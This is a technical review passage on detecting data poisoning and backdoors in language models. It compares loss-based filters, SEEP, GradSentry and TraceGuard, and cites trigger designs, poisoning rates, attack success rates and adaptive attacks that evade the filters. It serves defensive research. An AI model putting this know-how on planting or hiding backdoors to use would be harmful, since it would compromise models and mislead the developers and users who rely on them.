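Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested a high-loss filter on a model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model to classify texts by sentiment or toxicity, using ten datasets of about 500 examples each. They added 100 dirty-label examples, which were negative texts that mentioned "James Bond" but were labelled positive. After ten epochs, the model classified 92.8% of negative texts about James Bond as positive, across 13 tasks it had not been trained on.

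The filter ranked every example from highest to lowest loss after the model had trained on the poisoned data for two epochs. The top 6.3%, about 315 examples, contained 50 of the poisoned examples, or half of them. Roughly five in six of the flagged examples were therefore clean. A random sample of the same size would have contained about six poisoned examples.

After Wan and colleagues discarded the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss and retrained the model, the attack success rate was 35.2% and validation accuracy was 3.0% lower. The filter weakened the attack a good deal, but the 50 poisoned examples it missed probably still had some effect.

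The poison had high losses partly because its labels were wrong and partly because the attack favoured texts that a similar model would get wrong, so the result may not carry over to other poison. In the same study, 100 clean-label examples produced an attack success rate of 55.6% without a defence, but Wan and colleagues do not report testing the filter on them.

### When to read the loss

The filter worked much less well when Wan and colleagues read the losses earlier or later.

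| Epochs of fine-tuning before reading the loss | Share of the data to discard to remove half the poison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model has not learned the tasks, so its loss is high on both clean and poisoned examples. Ranking the examples by loss still does better than chance, probably because the model learned something in pretraining about which texts are favourable. After six epochs, the model has learned the poisoned examples, and the filter does slightly worse than discarding examples at random.

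The attack's success rate rose on a similar schedule. It was only 21.4% after two epochs, and most of the increase came between the third and sixth epochs. Validation accuracy rose much sooner and was within 4.5% of its final value after two epochs. Wan and colleagues suggest that a developer could stop training at that point and accept the lower accuracy. A developer could also measure the losses when validation accuracy levels off, although Wan and colleagues did not test this.

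Measuring the loss after two epochs will not suit every model. Wan and colleagues found that larger models needed less training to reach the same attack success rate, so a measurement early enough for a model with 3 billion parameters could be too late for one with 11 billion. In practice, a defender does not know the trigger and so cannot check whether the measurement came too late.

Language models for code can also learn backdoors late. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024) reports that these models hardly respond to triggers early in fine-tuning and become more sensitive to them as training continues. ABL relies on the opposite pattern in image classifiers, which learn backdoors quickly. Language models do learn some other text backdoors quickly, as image classifiers do.

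### SEEP and the lowest losses

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, start from the examples that the model fits best. Their defence uses the loss only to find a small sample of the poison, then looks for similar examples in the model's internal features. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on the suspect dataset for three epochs. After each epoch, record the probability p that it gives to each example's label.
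2. Score each example by the average of 1/(1 − p) over the three epochs.
3. Take the 1% of examples with the highest scores as seeds.
4. Add the five nearest neighbours of each seed, measured by the features in the model's last hidden layer. Repeat with the enlarged set until the new neighbours lie too far from where the seeds are concentrated.
5. Discard everything in the set and train a new model on the rest.

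The score in the second step magnifies differences between very low losses. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 give losses of 0.010 and 0.001, which are hard to tell apart beside a clean example's loss of 0.5, but their scores are 100 and 1,000. When He and colleagues averaged the probability p instead of this score, some clean examples got into the seeds and brought in their clean neighbours. In one test on film reviews, the false positive rate rose from 5.7% to 46.2%, and the share of poison missed rose from 9.5% to 37.4%.

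He and colleagues tested SEEP on four text datasets, mostly with a poisoning rate of 20%. The next table shows two of the four attacks, one that inserts a fixed sentence as the trigger and one that replaces several words with synonyms. The low-loss filter in the table ranks examples by the same score as SEEP and discards the same number, but does not look for neighbours. The last column shows how often a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's answer by mistake.

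| Data | Trigger | No defence | Low-loss filter | SEEP | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Film reviews | Replaced words | 97.7% | 95.6% | 29.4% | 22.4% |
| Questions paired with sentences | Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Questions paired with sentences | Replaced words | 99.2% | 48.8% | 15.6% | 13.4% |

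The low-loss filter alone worked against the attack that inserted a sentence, but failed against the one that replaced words. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the subtler trigger, which the model needed more training to connect with the target label. Many of the poisoned examples therefore did not have especially low losses, but they lay close together in the model's feature space, so SEEP could find them by starting from the few that did have low losses.

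Averaged over the four attacks, SEEP missed 0.3% to 2.4% of the poison, depending on the dataset. Its false positive rate varied more, from 0.4% on the paired questions and sentences to 13.4% on news articles. On clean datasets it lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, although it always starts by treating 1% of the examples as poison.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, SEEP lowered the success rate of the replaced-words attack from 83.9% to 26.3% on film reviews and from 95.1% to 29.6% on the paired questions and sentences. With ABL, which also starts from the examples with the lowest loss, the attack still succeeded 93.9% of the time on the second dataset. At poisoning rates of 5% and above, ABL cut the success rate there to 0.2% or less. According to He and colleagues, ABL failed at 1% because it chose the wrong examples as its sample of poisoned data.

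The models had seen very different amounts of poison when researchers measured their losses, which may explain why SEEP and the high-loss filter both succeeded despite seeming to contradict each other. In the test by Wan and colleagues, the model trained for two epochs on data with 100 poisoned examples, so it encountered poison 200 times. In SEEP's test on film reviews, a fifth of the 67,349 examples were poisoned, so the model saw about 13,500 poisoned examples before the first measurement. Souly and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor planted in fine-tuning depends mainly on how many poisoned examples the model has trained on, and much less on their share of the data. The direction of the loss signal may well depend on the same number. A defender who doesn't know how much poison the data contain cannot calculate that number from the epoch count alone.

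### A high-loss filter that ranked the poison last

In October 2026, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* retested the filter that Wan and colleagues had used. The researchers again fine-tuned for two epochs on poisoned data, then ranked examples by the average loss of the reference answer. They used newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and compared the loss filter with one that flags inputs with high perplexity under GPT-2.

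| Task | Poisoning rate | AUROC, high loss | AUROC, low loss | AUROC, high input perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 5% | 0.029 | 0.971 | 0.414 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 10% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.098 |
| Open-ended questions | 2% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.084 |

On the second and third tasks, nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than nearly every clean one. The low-loss figures are the high-loss figures with the ranking reversed.

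This is probably because the models had already learned to give the attacker's answer when the trigger appeared, but still had to work out the sentiment of a clean tweet, for example. In the earlier test, the attack was only starting to work after two epochs. The same rule, applied at the same epoch, can therefore find poison in one dataset and keep it in another.

Input perplexity failed for a different reason. The poisoned inputs were easier for GPT-2 to predict than the clean ones, even though it had not trained on the poison. Poisoned tweets had a median perplexity of 59, compared with 233 for clean tweets. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, the perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poison in the multiple-choice questions and none in the other two tasks.

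### Why reversing the ranking is not enough

The researchers knew which examples were poisoned when they found that the ranking was reversed, and they say only that filtering in the opposite direction may help. A defender has to choose the direction without knowing which examples are poisoned, so the AUROC of 1.000 does not mean the problem is solved.

A filter that discards the wrong end of the loss ranking removes clean data and keeps the poison, as a high-loss filter would have done on these three tasks. If the poison resembles that in the test by Wan and colleagues, a low-loss filter would keep most of it. A defender could discard both ends of the ranking, which neither study tested, but this would remove twice as much data and still miss poison in the middle.

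The researchers compared the poisoned examples with an equal number of clean ones. This balance does not affect AUROC, but it does affect the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. When poison is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false flags, as the calculation at the start of the report shows. A small set of clean examples also cannot show that the false positive rate is very low. If a filter flags none of 500 clean examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

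The clean examples in the comparison also came from the same task as the poisoned ones. Real fine-tuning sets mix many tasks, and some are much easier to predict than others. A model may soon have almost no loss on stock refusals, answers copied from the question, or near-duplicates of other examples, and these could have lower losses than a poisoned answer to a difficult question. A low-loss filter on the mixed dataset would then discard whole groups of easy but useful examples before it reached the poison. Ranking within each task would help, provided the defender knows each example's task.

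The researchers ran each setting only once, so the results do not show how much the losses would vary between training runs. Wan and colleagues had found that attack success could vary noticeably between runs with the same number of poisoned examples. Chance alone is unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the 2026 test, but the reversed ranking may not be as accurate on other models, other datasets or poison designed to evade a low-loss filter.

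### Pretraining, where the model sees most text once

Defenders in pretraining have far more text to search. In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, an average of roughly one poisoned document per billion tokens. A similar number of poisoned documents made the backdoor effective regardless of model size, so adding clean data makes the poison harder to find without making the attack much weaker.

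With one pass over the data, each document has a single loss reading and no trajectory. Fine-tuning may also offer only one reading, since Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in a model with 8 billion parameters during a single epoch of fine-tuning. A single pass helps the defender in one respect, because the loss on each document is computed just before the model trains on it for the first time. However, the model may have already trained on other documents with the same trigger. Attacks with 100 documents failed, which suggests that the model needs more than 100 to learn the backdoor. If so, the trigger's effect should still be hard to predict in many of the early ones.

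How clearly poisoned documents would show up in the loss depends on what the backdoor does. The main attack by Souly and colleagues taught models to produce gibberish by training them on documents that contained tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Random tokens are unpredictable, so even a model that has learned the backdoor should have an average loss of about ln 200,000, or 12.2, on them unless it has memorised them. If ordinary text has a loss of about 2.5 per token, these documents should stand out, but so would clean documents full of serial numbers or garbled text.

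Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. German sentences are ordinary text to a model trained on both languages, so only the first few words after the trigger should have a high loss. In a document of 1,000 tokens with a loss of 2.5 each, raising the loss of one token to 10 increases the average only to 2.5075. A defender could look at the highest loss in each document instead, but unusual names and typing errors in clean text also produce high losses on single tokens.

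There appears to be no published test of loss monitoring as a way to find poisoned documents in pretraining. The closest experiment is in a paper by Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, which measures the harm that poison does to the whole model. They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data were poisoned and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

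Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are fitted numbers that change with the size of the model and the length of training.

This comparison needs a matching clean model and does not identify any documents. Halder and colleagues also used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do, because they were studying general damage. If C and a were both 1, poison making up 0.00016% of the tokens, as in the largest run by Souly and colleagues, would raise perplexity by 0.00016%. A developer would hardly notice such a change, and a backdoor is designed not to affect ordinary performance.

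Developers extract text from web pages and filter it for quality before pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that these steps may remove poisoned content, and introduces HALFLIFE, a method for measuring how much of it survives. The study looks at text from across the web because earlier work concentrated on small sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining collection. If defenders knew what survives, they would know which kinds of poison a loss monitor still has to find.

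### Gradients instead of losses

Several defences from 2026 look for other signs of poison, but reading the text itself is not always enough. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of filters on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics problems. The filters were three detectors of unusual text, applied to the instructions, the answers and both together, and a language model that judged each example for relevance, safety and privacy. Most found none of the poison, which read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

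*GradSentry* examines each example's gradient, which shows how the example would change the model. It computes the gradient for the last layer, which turns internal features into token probabilities, and arranges part of it as a table of numbers. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then breaks the table into separate directions and gives the strength of each. GradSentry keeps the 16 strongest, divides each strength by their total to get shares q₁ to q₁₆, and computes

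H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + q₁₆ ln q₁₆) / ln 16

This score, the spectral entropy, is 1 if all the directions are equally strong and close to 0 if one dominates. For example, with four directions and ln 4 in place of ln 16, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a score of 0.12.

GradSentry gave poisoned examples higher scores than clean ones. The researchers suggest that clean examples mostly strengthen patterns the model already has, whereas training on a poisoned example has to preserve the normal task and also link the trigger to the attacker's output, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The score depends only on the gradient's shape, so multiplying the whole gradient by ten would leave it unchanged. GradSentry therefore ignores the gradient's overall size, which in a simple classifier rises and falls with the loss.

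GradSentry also avoids having to choose when to take the reading, because it scores the data before fine-tuning begins. It sets its threshold at the lowest point between the two peaks in the score distribution, or at a fixed value of 0.7 if there are no clear peaks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

GradSentry caught all the poison in tests on four question-answering datasets with four attacks each, at a poisoning rate of 10%. After filtering and fine-tuning, no attack ever succeeded. On three of the datasets, about 95% or more of the flagged examples were poisoned. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, only 54% to 58% were. GradSentry still caught all the poison at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. On clean data, it kept an average of 97.2% of the examples, but only 89.4% on WebQA.

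All four attacks taught the model the same output, an invitation to click a malicious link. This invitation is out of place in the answer to almost any question, and the researchers attribute part of GradSentry's success to the distinctive gradient it produces. It is less clear whether GradSentry would catch poison whose answers look normal, such as a wrong choice in a multiple-choice question. GradSentry caught all the poison from an adaptive attacker who diluted it with ordinary content, but the researchers did not test an attacker who designs poison directly to lower the score. They leave pretraining to future work.

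### Properties that an attack needs

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a few poisoned examples can change a large model only if they repeat a pattern and push the model in the same direction. An attacker can make each example look normal, but removing the repetition or the shared push should weaken the attack. This resembles ABL's claim that stronger attacks are easier to detect, but TraceGuard looks for the evidence in the data and does not train the target model.

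TraceGuard is designed for pictures with captions or other text, so its results do not apply directly to models trained on text alone. It uses existing models to convert each picture and text into a list of numbers, then finds the nearest neighbours of every example. If an attacker puts the same phrase in the captions of pictures of many different objects, the captions are close to each other but the pictures are not. TraceGuard looks for such patterns using six measures, including how well the neighbours by picture agree with the neighbours by text, how often a phrase occurs in the dataset, and whether deleting the phrase makes a caption fit its picture's neighbours better.

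The method combines the six measures into five rankings and looks for examples near the top of several. It then decides how much to discard based on how sharply these examples differ from the rest, and adjusts the selection by looking for shared phrases or sudden drops in the measures. The defender does not have to supply the poisoning rate.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In models trained on the data TraceGuard kept, the attack success rate or a similar measure was at most 1% for 13 of the attacks. The choice of examples mattered more than the number removed. Against the BadCLIP++ attack, discarding the same number of examples at random left the success rate above 87%, compared with 4.2% for TraceGuard.

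Removing most of the poisoned examples did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned examples from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack success rate after retraining was 94.0%, slightly higher than without the defence. In a separate test of the same attack, removing all the poisoned examples lowered the success rate to 1.55%.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard works. In one version of BadCLIP++, the share of poison caught fell to 1%, but the attack success rate without any defence also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%. Hiding the shared pattern greatly weakened the attack, as the theory predicts. A second attack, which uses text as its trigger, fit the theory less well. After the attacker adapted it, TraceGuard caught only 12.7% of its poison, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

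TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean datasets with a single source, and 20% from a clean dataset that mixed several sources. When Li and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate of BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%.
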